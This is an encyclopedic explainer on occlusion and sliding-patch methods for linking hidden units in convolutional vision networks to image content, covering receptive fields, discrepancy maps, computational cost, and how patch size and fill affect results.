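# Occlusion and patch-based methods for linking neuron activations to image content in vision networks

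## What does it mean to link a unit in a vision network to image content?

Occlusion and patch-based methods test what a component of a vision network, a neural network that processes images, responds to. A researcher covers part of an image, cuts a fragment out of it or pastes an object into it, and records how the component's activation (the number it computes) changes. The aim is to link the component to something a person could point to in a picture, such as an edge, a wheel or a dog's head. Researchers have to look for this link because nobody specifies what the intermediate components respond to. Their responses result from training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network gives the right answers.

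### From image to activation maps

Much of this work concerns convolutional networks, the dominant design for image recognition in the 2010s. Such a network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its first layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values it covers, adds the products and, in most designs, sets any negative total to zero. It then moves the filter by a fixed step, called the stride, and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The results from all positions form an activation map, a grid of values that are high where the image resembles the pattern in the weights and low or zero elsewhere.

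Every filter produces its own map, or channel. The second layer sweeps its filters over the whole stack of first-layer maps, so it can combine edges into corners or fur-like textures, and later layers build on those combinations. A pooling step between some layers shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers often have no grid. Each neuron in them gives one number for the whole image, and the numbers from the final layer are the scores for the possible answers, such as "beagle" or "fire engine".

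A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of another layer. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) counts units this way, so the first convolutional layer of its networks has 96 units, each with a 55 by 55 map of values, and the fifth has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 map. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) notes that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in a channel. A channel applies the same weights at every position, so it can be active for a dog on the left or right of the picture, while a single position in its map depends on only one region of the image.

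That region is the position's theoretical receptive field, and its size follows from the filter widths and strides. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012 and whose architecture Zhou and colleagues reused, makes an easy example. Its first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time. A position in a first-layer map therefore depends on 11 pixels across, and its neighbour's region starts 4 pixels further on. The pooling step that follows takes in three neighbouring positions, which reaches two steps further: 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. Pooling has a stride of 2, so positions now lie 8 pixels apart, and a second-layer filter five positions wide adds 4 × 8 = 32 pixels, for a total of 51. By the last pooling step the field has grown to 195 pixels, in an image about 227 pixels wide. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional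 Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁

Here r is the width of the receptive field in pixels, kₗ is the filter width of layer l, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the strides of the layers before it. Pooling steps count as layers. Because the strides multiply, widening a filter by one position adds far more pixels to the field in a deep layer than in a shallow one.

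In later networks, the theoretical receptive field is too large to be informative. Araujo and colleagues compute fields 483 pixels wide for a 50-layer ResNet and 1,507 for a 152-layer one, wider than the images these networks usually process. Any pixel can then affect most positions in the final map, but pixels near the centre of a position's field have more influence because they have more paths through the network to that position. The empirical receptive field, the area that measurably affects a unit's activation, is usually much smaller, and occlusion is one way to measure it.

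### Three claims about a dog unit

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. The unit is strongly active on pictures of dogs, and Olah and colleagues consider it a detector of dog heads in any pose. The sentence "this unit detects dogs" can express three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

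Linking a unit to image content may mean identifying which pixels in a particular image activate it. Suppose the unit is active in a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The activation map gives a rough idea of the location, since its peak will probably lie somewhere over the dog, but the receptive field of that peak may also include the grass and the owner's shoes. If covering the snout makes the activation collapse, while covering the grass leaves it unchanged, the cause lies at the snout, though this finding applies only to that photograph.

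To say that a unit detects dog heads is to claim that dog heads activate it in any photograph and that other things mostly do not. The drop in activation when the snout is covered is not enough to establish this, because it would also occur if the unit responded to shiny black blobs, short fur or the muzzle of any animal. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector. If a texture rarely appears in a dataset except on dogs, ordinary photographs will not distinguish the two. Their evidence for the dog unit combines the photographs that activate it most with images optimised to raise its activation, and they suggest adding computer-generated dog heads seen from different angles. Even this evidence can miss a second kind of content that activates the unit, because some units are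 polysemantic. One unit in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Linking a unit to content can also mean identifying its function, or what the network uses it for. A unit could be active on every dog in the dataset without affecting any of the network's answers, or it could matter mainly for a different class, such as dog sled. The usual way to find out is ablation, which means switching the unit off and checking how the output changes. Feucht and Bau recount an experiment on a scene classifier in which removing a single unit associated with snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10 percent. For the dog unit, the comparable result would be lower accuracy on dog breeds. Function can also be read from the weights. Olah and colleagues did this for units that respond to curves and found that units for circles and spirals in later layers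 take input from them.

What activates a unit can differ a good deal from what the unit contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a language model neuron that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active did not mention John. Similarly, a vision unit that is active for a consistent set of dog pictures might contribute something those pictures don't suggest, and covering parts of them would not reveal it.

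An occlusion result is direct evidence only of which image regions affect a unit's activation. Identifying the content the unit responds to requires many images and a deliberate search for counterexamples, and identifying its function requires an experiment inside the network.

### Hidden units, final answers and gradients

Covering part of an image can show how that part affects any number the network computes, whether a hidden unit's activation or the final score for a class. Zhou and colleagues studied both. For the class score, they used images in which people had outlined every object. They removed the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the image. In bedroom pictures, the bed remained in 87 percent of cases, a wall in 28 percent and a window in 21 percent. So the network as a whole relies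 heavily on beds to recognise bedrooms. This result doesn't show whether any single hidden unit responds to beds, so they studied the units separately by sliding small occluders over the images.

In the dog example, the score for "beagle" might fall when the leash is removed from the picture while the dog unit stays exactly as active as before, because the score combines evidence from many units. Training also ties each output neuron to a label, whereas a hidden unit has no name until someone looks at the images that activate it and chooses one. A hasty choice can bias all later interpretation of the unit.

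*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) divides methods for linking units to image content into those that modify the input and those that work backwards through the network's structure. Occlusion is of the first kind. It treats everything below the unit as a black box, so researchers change the image, run the network again and compare the unit's activations. The simplest backward method computes a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel alone changed very slightly. One backward pass covers all the pixels, whereas occlusion needs a new run for every position of the patch.

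The gradient takes less computation than intervention, but it measures only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the dog unit's activation levels off at 10, and a photograph supplies evidence worth 12, of which the snout provides 7. Dimming the snout slightly leaves the total above 10 and the activation unchanged, so the gradient at the snout is zero. Covering the snout leaves evidence worth 5, and the activation falls by half. The zero gradient would wrongly suggest that the unit doesn't depend on the snout. Intervention can also mislead, because a photograph with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training set, and as Grün and colleagues note, the square itself may affect the activations in unpredictable ways.

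### Features that span several units

The dog unit is a convenient case because one channel seems to carry the content by itself. Olah and colleagues define a feature more broadly as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest case, but "dog head" might be 0.7 of one unit plus 0.6 of another minus 0.4 of a third, with none of the three interpretable alone. To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features from a long list, then reconstructs the activations from those few. Training typically penalises reconstruction errors and discourages using many features at once. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) describes the number of features as a "knob" for resolution, with a longer list giving a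 finer view of the model. Whether researchers need this second network is again in dispute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models describe the computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributing the illegible late layers of InceptionV1 mainly to flaws in its architecture. With those flaws repaired, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer easy to interpret, though the essay presents its general thesis as a working hypothesis. An occlusion test works on units or directions, since a direction also has a value on every image, and one can cover the dog's snout and see whether that value falls.

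### Origins in neuroscience

*Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) traces the term "receptive field" to Charles Sherrington, who used it in 1906 for the area of skin that sets off a scratch reflex. In the 1930s Haldan Hartline applied it to vision, shining light on a frog's retina and noting which spots excited a given nerve fibre. From 1959 on, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel moved bars and edges of light across a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and found cells in the visual cortex that responded most strongly to a particular orientation. Kunihiko Fukushima modelled the Neocognitron, the 1980 forerunner of convolutional networks, on the cell types they described. The design of convolutional networks therefore offered some precedent for testing their units as if they were cells.

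Bars work well as stimuli for cells early in the visual pathway but are of little use in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage that monkeys need to recognise objects. Charles Gross and colleagues found cells there that responded to such things as the silhouette of a hand. Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, recounts how Gross's group tried to build effective shapes from elementary wavy contours but made little progress, because a cell's response to a composite outline was far from the sum of its responses to the parts. They had also tried starting with an object that excited the cell and simplifying it.

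Keiji Tanaka's laboratory turned this into a systematic procedure. The researchers showed a monkey many model animals and plants, picked the one that excited the cell most, and put its image on a screen. They then simplified the image step by step while recording from the cell, to find the simplest version that still produced the maximal response. For one cell, they reduced a water bottle to an upright ellipse with a projection below it. Another cell responded best to a model pear, and it required a rounded head joined to a rounded body by a smooth, concave neck. It did not respond to the head or body alone, or when the head was square. A neck with sharp corners or straight sides cut the response by 78 or 85 percent. Someone who had seen only the effective objects might well have called this a pear cell, much as one might call a network unit a dog unit based on the photographs that activate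 it most.

After studying hundreds of such cases, Tanaka concluded that most of these cells require moderately complex features, richer than an orientation or a colour but simpler than a whole object. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, reports the responses of 674 cells to 1,084 images of objects. Images from one category tended to evoke similar patterns across the cells, even though single cells responded to simpler physical features. This is a reason to consider directions in a network's activation space as well as single units.

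Rohit and Chakravarthy (2011), in *A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal cortex*, repeated the simplification procedure on a small convolutional network trained on 12 of Tanaka's images. Neurons tuned to one image responded much less when a reduced version replaced it. Three years later, Zhou and colleagues named Tanaka's work as an inspiration for their own simplified images. Evidence from networks also favors starting with a natural picture and removing things from it. Fu presented 33,984 black and white bars to units in AlexNet and two later networks. The resulting receptive-field maps became unreliable in later layers, where bars activate the units much less than natural images do.

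Studying a network also avoids the main practical difficulty of the monkey experiments. Experimenters can record from a living cell only for a short time, so they have to guess which simplifications are worth trying. A trained network normally gives the same activation for the same image every time, and a program can remove each small piece of the image in turn.

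## How does sliding an occluding patch show what drives a unit?

To run an occlusion test, a researcher takes an image that clearly activates the unit and moves a small patch across it step by step. If the activation falls when the patch hides some content, that content was necessary for the original level of activation.

### The calculation

For every position p of the occluder, the researcher computes

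D(p) = A(x) − A(xₚ)

where x is the original image, xₚ is the same image with the occluder at p, and A is the unit's activation. Step by step:

1. Run the network on the original image and store A(x).
2. Replace the pixels under the occluder with the fill, for example plain grey.
3. Run the network on the altered image and subtract the new activation from the stored one.
4. Restore the pixels, move the occluder by its stride, and repeat.
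5. Arrange the differences in a grid by position. This grid is the discrepancy map.

In this example with invented numbers, a photograph 224 pixels wide shows a dog's head, with a cat to the lower right. The dog unit's activation is 10. An occluder 56 pixels wide that moves 56 pixels at a time has 4 × 4 = 16 positions, and each cell below gives the original activation minus the activation with that part covered.

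| | Left | Centre left | Centre right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 9.8 = 0.2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Upper middle | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Lower middle | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 | 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 | 10 − 11.5 = −1.5 |
| Bottom | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

The difference of 6 is over the snout, and the difference of 3 is over the eyes. The differences need not add up to the original activation, so the 6 doesn't mean that the snout supplies 60 percent of it. If the unit responded only to a snout and eyes together, covering either one could reduce the activation to zero.

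The −1.5 lies over the cat's face. Covering the face raised the activation, so the cat was probably suppressing the unit, as happens when a unit has negative weights on cat-related units in the layer below. Alternatively, the occluder itself, with its straight edges, may have excited the unit. A single map can't distinguish these explanations, but repeating the test with another fill may.

Maps from different sources don't all use the same sign. MathWorks' MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* subtracts in the order given above, so positive values mark content that raises the activation. Some researchers instead plot the activation under the occluder, so low values mark the important places. Fu's (2022) script *occluder discrepancy*, which adapts the method of Zhou and colleagues, takes the absolute value of the difference. The snout and the cat would both stand out on that map, which is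 fine for finding how far a receptive field extends but hides whether each one raises or lowers the activation.

When the stride is smaller than the patch, every pixel falls under several patches, so the method needs a rule for combining their differences. The occlusion tool in Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch, averages them. Fu's script at first added each difference to the whole area the patch covered. A colleague pointed out that this blurred the map by the width of the patch, and the revised script marks only the patch's centre.

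### Choosing what to record

The formula treats the activation as one number, but a channel has a whole map of them, 169 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. The researcher has to reduce them to a single value, usually by reading one position, taking the maximum or adding them all up. (The mean gives the same picture as the sum, divided by 169.)

Now suppose the photograph contains two dogs. The map peaks at 10 over one dog and at 9 over the other, and the grass produces an activation of 0.2 at each of 100 other positions. Covering a dog removes its peak and changes nothing else. Covering some of the grass reduces the activation to zero at 40 of those positions.

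| Recorded value | Original | Drop, first dog covered | Drop, second dog covered | Drop, grass covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the highest peak | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum over the map | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over the map | 39 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Root of the summed squares | 13.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

Reading the activation at a single position makes the second dog look irrelevant, although the channel responds to it strongly. Even with one dog in the picture, this method can exaggerate the patch's effect. Covering an ear may shift the peak to the neighbouring position, so the activation at the original position falls much more than the response of the channel as a whole. Reading a single position is still the right choice for measuring a receptive field, because each position has its own, and Fu's script uses this method.

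Taking the maximum nearly hides both dogs, because when the patch covers one, the other still sets the maximum. Taking the sum finds both but scores the grass almost as highly. A compromise is to square the values, add them and take the square root of the total, which favours strong peaks without ignoring all but one. DNNBrain, a toolkit for comparing networks with brains, offers this method, the maximum and the mean in its *dnn_rf_sw* command. The finished map doesn't show which method was used, so a map published without that information is hard to interpret.

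Captum leaves the decision to the user. Its tool for hidden units accepts one position, a block of positions (which it sums) or any function the user writes. It can also record a layer's input instead of its output, which matters when the layer turns negative totals into zero. If the total for the dog unit rises from −3 to −1 when the patch covers the cat, the activation is zero both times and the discrepancy map shows nothing. For the same reason, occlusion can't show which content an inactive unit depends on, because the activation is already zero and can't fall. DNNBrain's worked example, *Occluder Map*, accordingly tells users to find images that strongly activate the unit before they cover anything.

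### Checking another method with a grey square

The best-known early use of occlusion on a hidden unit was to check a different technique. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) tried to draw the part of an image that causes a given activation. They kept that activation, set every other value in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. On the forward run, they had stored the position that supplied the maximum at each pooling step, and they sent the value back to that position. They reversed the convolutions by applying each filter flipped. The result, a deconvolution picture, resembles a fragment of the original image in which the structures that contributed most stand out.

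Deconvolution pictures can suggest things that the top-activating images don't. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine image patches with the highest activation seemed to have little in common, but the deconvolution pictures highlighted the grass behind the objects. Since the backward procedure itself could produce a striking picture, Zeiler and Fergus needed evidence from the forward pass.

In "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks", Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three test images. For each image, they chose the fifth-layer channel with the strongest response. At each position of the square, they recorded that channel's activation, summed over its feature map, and the probability of the correct class. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the deconvolution picture for the strongest channel showed the dog's face. When the square covered the face, both the channel's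 activation and the probability of "Pomeranian" fell. With the face covered and a nearby ball visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball".

In the other two images, the strongest channel and the classifier depended on different things. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the probability of "car wheel" was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound among other objects, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference to the classifier's use of many channels, so a heat map of the class score doesn't reliably show what drives even the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer.

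Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the deconvolution pictures show the structure that stimulates a channel, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They present three images with one channel each, and they describe the agreement between the maps without measuring it. A drop in the channel's activity when the square covers a region also confirms only the location of what stimulates it. Zeiler and Fergus observe that their pictures exaggerate distinguishing details, such as the eyes and noses of dogs, and a square large enough to hide a face can't show whether that emphasis is accurate.

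### The same facial part in five dogs

The 2013 preprint of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* includes another occlusion experiment, which the published version omits. It tests whether a network treats a left eye, for example, as the same part in different photographs, even though nobody has taught it about parts. Zeiler and Fergus took five random images of dogs facing the camera and masked the right eye in each, then the left eye, the nose and, for comparison, random parts of the animal.

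This time they recorded a whole layer. For image i they subtracted the layer's activations with the mask, x̃ᵢ, from those without it, xᵢ:

εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

Only the sign of each entry matters from here on, meaning whether masking lowered an activation, raised it or left it alone. They compared the signs for every pair of dogs and counted the entries that disagreed, a count known as the Hamming distance H:

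Δ = Σ H(sign εᵢ, sign εⱼ), over all pairs with i ≠ j

A low score means that hiding the part changes the layer in a similar way for different dogs. They averaged the disagreement as follows.

| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

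In layer 5, the eyes score well below the random parts. The result for the nose is weaker because its range overlaps with that of the random parts. Zeiler and Fergus take the layer 5 scores as a sign that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. In layer 7 there is no clear difference, which they suggest may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

The position of the masks offers another explanation. Layer 5 still has a spatial grid, and dogs that face the camera tend to have their left eyes in roughly the same place. Masking those eyes disturbs the same grid cells in every image, whereas random masks disturb different cells, so some of the gap would appear even if the network did not represent eyes. Masks at matching positions on something other than the face would have separated the two explanations. The experiment is useful today for its design, which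 shows that occlusion can measure a pattern of change across many units as easily as a change in one.

### Measuring the empirical receptive field

Zhou and colleagues used the sliding patch to measure how much of the image actually affects a unit. They studied two networks, one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures to classify objects and the other trained on 2.4 million pictures of places, such as bedrooms and art galleries, to classify scenes.

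They first ran 200,000 images, about half of them objects and half scenes, through each network. For every unit, they kept the K images with the highest activation (the paper gives no value for K). They then made copies of each image, placing an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels at a different position in each copy, on a grid with a stride of 3. They report about 5,000 copies per image. This is consistent with an image 227 pixels wide and high, where the patch's left edge can be at pixel 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 216, which gives 73 positions across and 73 down, or 5,329 in all.

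Zhou and colleagues measured the change in activation for each occluded copy, which gave them one discrepancy map per image. The object may be on the left of one photograph and on the right of the next, so they aligned the maps before averaging them. For each image, they found the position in the channel where the activation peaked, located the corresponding point in the image, and shifted the map to put that point at the centre. Averaging the K shifted maps reduces effects peculiar to one photograph and leaves the region around a position that tends to affect the activation there.

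| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

At pool1, the pooling step after the first layer, the measured receptive field is nearly as large as the theoretical one. At pool5, it is little more than a third of the theoretical width and about 14 percent of the area. A pool5 unit that could in principle respond to the layout of most of a room typically depends on a region the size of a lamp or a head. The sizes hardly differ between the two networks, even though one was trained on objects and the other on scenes, which suggests that the architecture influences the size more than the training task does.

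The figure of 72 pixels depends on how the field was measured. It comes from the images that activate each unit most and a patch of one size and fill, and it changes with how large a drop has to be before a pixel counts as inside the field. The alignment is also imprecise. A pool5 value is the largest of nine conv5 values whose centres lie 16 pixels apart, so the content responsible can be 16 pixels to either side of the point used for centring. This spreads out the average and probably makes the field look somewhat wider than it is for a single image. Averaging can also erase the field's shape. If a unit responds to a snout and an ear, and the dogs face left in half the photographs, the averaged field will look symmetrical.

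*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on reconstructing medical images, notes the same gap between theoretical and effective receptive fields. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025), on simulating materials, measures the effective field with gradients and adds that training adapts this field to correlations in the data.

*Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) slides a soft-edged patch in steps of 2 pixels over the input to a network that matches images with recordings from the primary visual cortex. The patch fades the picture towards its local average brightness, and the paper averages the maps from five repetitions. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, borrowed from brain imaging, in which grey covers the whole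 image except for a wedge or a ring. Each unit's activations across the different openings indicate which part of the visual field it prefers.

### The cost of many runs

For an image L pixels wide, an occluder w pixels wide and a stride of s, the number of runs is

N = 1 + (⌊(L − w) / s⌋ + 1)²

where the brackets mean rounding down and the extra 1 is the original image. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the work. If the patches tile the image without overlap, the formula reduces to 1 + (L/w)², the version given by Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*. With 16-pixel patches, that is 197 runs for an image 224 pixels wide and 262,145 for one 8,192 pixels wide.

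Studying every unit in a layer takes many more runs. If Zhou and colleagues had set K to 10, the 256 units of pool5 would have needed 256 × 10 × 5,329 runs, or about 13.6 million, compared with 200,000 to find the top-activating images. The total would be somewhat lower because some units share top images, and each run on a shared image gives the activations of all of them.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, found occlusion the slowest of three explanation methods it timed, but also the easiest to implement and the only one that works on any network, including those without usable gradients. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), by Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, compared occlusion with four methods that need only a single pass, using a network that looks for prostate cancer in tissue images. Occlusion took 1.06 seconds per image tile, while the other four took between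 0.04 and 0.11 seconds. Switching to one of them, HiResCAM, cut the total time for 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours. Three of the four also did better than occlusion at finding pixels whose removal lowers the network's score. Krebs and colleagues were explaining one network's final cancer score, so their results don't settle which method is best for a hidden unit, but they do suggest that occlusion's extra runs don't always produce a more faithful map.

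Sliding a patch across an image makes the network repeat nearly the same computation many times, because copies with the patch in different places share most of their pixels. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, store every layer's output for the original image and recompute only the part that the patch can affect. This produces exactly the same map up to 5 times faster, or up to 35 times faster if an approximate map is acceptable.

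For hidden units, researchers can reduce computation further by not running the layers above the unit. If they record a single position, patches outside its theoretical receptive field can't change the activation there, so Fu's script skips them. For a pool2 position, whose field is 67 pixels wide, only 19 × 19 = 361 of Zhou and colleagues' 5,329 patches would fit inside the field.

A gradient can replace the repeated runs altogether. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) approximates the effect of the occluder by multiplying the change in each covered pixel by the gradient at that pixel and adding the products:

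D(p) ≈ Σ gᵢ (xᵢ − cᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, xᵢ is the pixel's original value and cᵢ is its value under the occluder. The approximation relies on a small occluder changing the input only a little, but a patch that covers few pixels can still change them a lot. Like any gradient method, it also gives a blank map for a unit whose activation has levelled off.

Danese and colleagues still cover parts of the image and run the network each time, but they need fewer runs. Their method covers each square of a 4 by 4 grid in turn, splits the squares that matter most into quarters, and repeats this with the smaller squares down to the smallest size of interest. Reaching 16-pixel squares in the 8,192-pixel image takes seven rounds of splitting. If the method splits three squares each round, the search needs at most 17 + 4 × 3 × 7 = 101 runs. On tissue slides of more than a billion pixels,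 their full method, which adds some random masks, used a median of 176 runs.

The saving depends on the large squares correctly indicating which regions to test more finely. Danese and colleagues warn that a region can look unimportant when other regions carry the same evidence. In the photograph of two dogs, a search that recorded the maximum would find a drop of 1 for one dog and 0 for the other, and might never test the second more finely. An exhaustive map can also make such a region look unimportant, but a search stops testing it as well.

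### Tools for any channel

Several free and commercial tools now compute a discrepancy map for any channel the user names. In DNNBrain, the user specifies the network, layer, channel number, patch size, stride and value to record. Its example slides an 11 by 11 patch over an ImageNet photograph for unit 122 of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. The stride is 2 instead of Zhou and colleagues' 3, which raises the number of occluded copies to more than 11,000.

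Default region sizes differ widely between tools. Captum's tool for hidden units treats every number in the input as a separate region unless the user supplies a mask that groups them, and a colour image 224 pixels wide contains 150,528 numbers. MathWorks' function works on any layer and records the sum over the map. Its default occluder is a fifth of the image's width and moves a tenth of the width at a time, so the same image needs only about 120 runs. However, that occluder is 45 pixels wide, four times as wide as the one Zhou and colleagues used, and could cover a small dog's whole face.

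## How do the patch's size, fill and combinations change the result?

Occluders 11 and 45 pixels wide can give different maps of the same unit on the same photograph without either being wrong. Each map shows how the unit responds when certain pixels are replaced with certain values. The researcher chooses the pixels through the patch's size and shape, and the values through the fill.

### Patch size

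Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over a photograph and recorded the class score (*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The resulting map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, since removing many pixels together doesn't have the same effect as the sum of removing each one separately.

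A small patch can make the content that activates a unit look irrelevant. Suppose a unit responds only to fur and its activation levels off at 10. A dog's head fills 30 small squares of the image, and the fur in each square adds 0.5 to the evidence, for a total of 15. Covering any one square leaves 14.5, so the activation stays at 10 and the occlusion map is blank. Covering 12 squares leaves 9, so the activation drops by 1, and covering the whole head reduces it to zero.

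Larger patches make the location less certain. If a patch w pixels wide moves one pixel at a time, it overlaps something c pixels wide at c + w − 1 positions along a row. If the map records each result at the patch's centre, a snout 30 pixels wide can appear up to 40 pixels wide with an 11-pixel patch and up to 85 with a 56-pixel one. A large patch can also cover content with opposite effects. If it hides part of a dog, which excites the unit, and part of a cat, which suppresses it, the two effects partly cancel.

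Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, varied the window size on AlexNet. They were surprised that removing a single pixel measurably changed the prediction, but the resulting map's mix of positive and negative values was hard to interpret. Windows 10 pixels wide balanced sharpness and smoothness well, while very large ones blurred the map. The maps for larger windows were not simply averages of those for smaller ones, so smoothing a fine map does not replace testing a larger patch.

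These results concern class scores. For a hidden unit, the right patch size depends on the layer. An 11-pixel patch can cover everything that a first-layer position in AlexNet depends on. A typical pool5 unit in Zhou and colleagues' networks has a measured field 72 pixels wide, so the same patch covers only about 2 percent of its area. Trying several sizes is informative because content that matters only when a large patch covers it is probably either large or redundant, meaning that other content can take its place.

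Larger patches also need fewer runs, though *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that the map becomes coarser. Coarser maps can be easier to read. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compared occlusion maps made with 32-pixel patches to maps from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. The occlusion maps compressed to about 700 bytes each, and the Integrated Gradients maps to almost 6,000. The review takes the smaller size as a sign that the maps are easier to read, but also says that occlusion shows only the rough location.

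### What each fill removes and adds

A plain grey square removes what was there and adds four straight edges. For example, a first-layer filter might subtract the left pixel's brightness from the right pixel's. On an even sky with a brightness of 200, it outputs 200 − 200 = 0, but a grey square with a brightness of 120 changes the output to 200 − 120 = 80 along the square's right-hand side. Later layers combine such responses, so a unit that detects windows may respond to the square itself. If the unit's activation falls by 4 because the square hides a window and rises by 3 because of the square's outline, the map shows a drop of only 1.

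Grün and colleagues cite this sensitivity to edges as the reason to fill the patch with random pixels, as Zhou and colleagues did. Random pixels make the patch less likely to add a recognisable shape, but their fine grain is unlike most photographs and could excite a texture unit. Experiments with Grün and colleagues' software also showed that the colour of a plain box changes how important the hidden content appears. For example, if a unit responds to a dog's black nose, a black patch over the nose leaves much of the relevant colour in place.

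Many programs fill the patch with zeros, and the resulting colour depends on how they scale the image. Ancona and colleagues scaled photographs from −1 to 1, which makes zero a middle grey. In their handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1, so setting a background pixel to zero to remove it made it halfway between paper and ink. They defend zero because an input of all zeros often gives outputs near zero, but they call the choice arbitrary. Another common choice is the average colour of the training images. For ImageNet this is a brownish grey, with red, green and blue values of 124, 116 and 104 in *Hide and Seek* (2026).

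Filling the masked region with a blur avoids the hard outline. *Hide and Seek* blurs the whole image, then copies the blurred version into the masked region. This destroys detail and shape but mostly preserves the region's average colour, although some colour from outside leaks in near the border. A well-known set of maps for agents that play Atari games also uses blur as the fill. *Hide and Seek* also includes a hue shift, which changes a region's colour but not its structure.

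The choice of fill can determine whether a unit appears to depend on the covered region. Suppose one unit responds to the colour green and another to the texture of grass, and a researcher alters part of a lawn in an image. The table shows the expected results, based on what each fill removes.

| Fill | Unit for green | Unit for grass texture |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Activation falls | Activation falls |
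| Blur | Little change | Activation falls |
| Hue shift from green to purple | Activation falls | Little change |
| Generated background that continues the lawn | Little change | Little change |

A grey fill alone doesn't distinguish the two units. The blur and the hue shift do, while a generated background makes both units look as if they don't depend on the lawn. Different results from different fills can therefore be evidence about a unit, if the researcher knows what each fill leaves in the patch.

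### Off-distribution images and generated backgrounds

An image with an artificial patch is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, point out that a drop may come from losing the covered content or from the image looking unnatural. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) raises the same concern about constant fills in the classification of satellite and aerial images.

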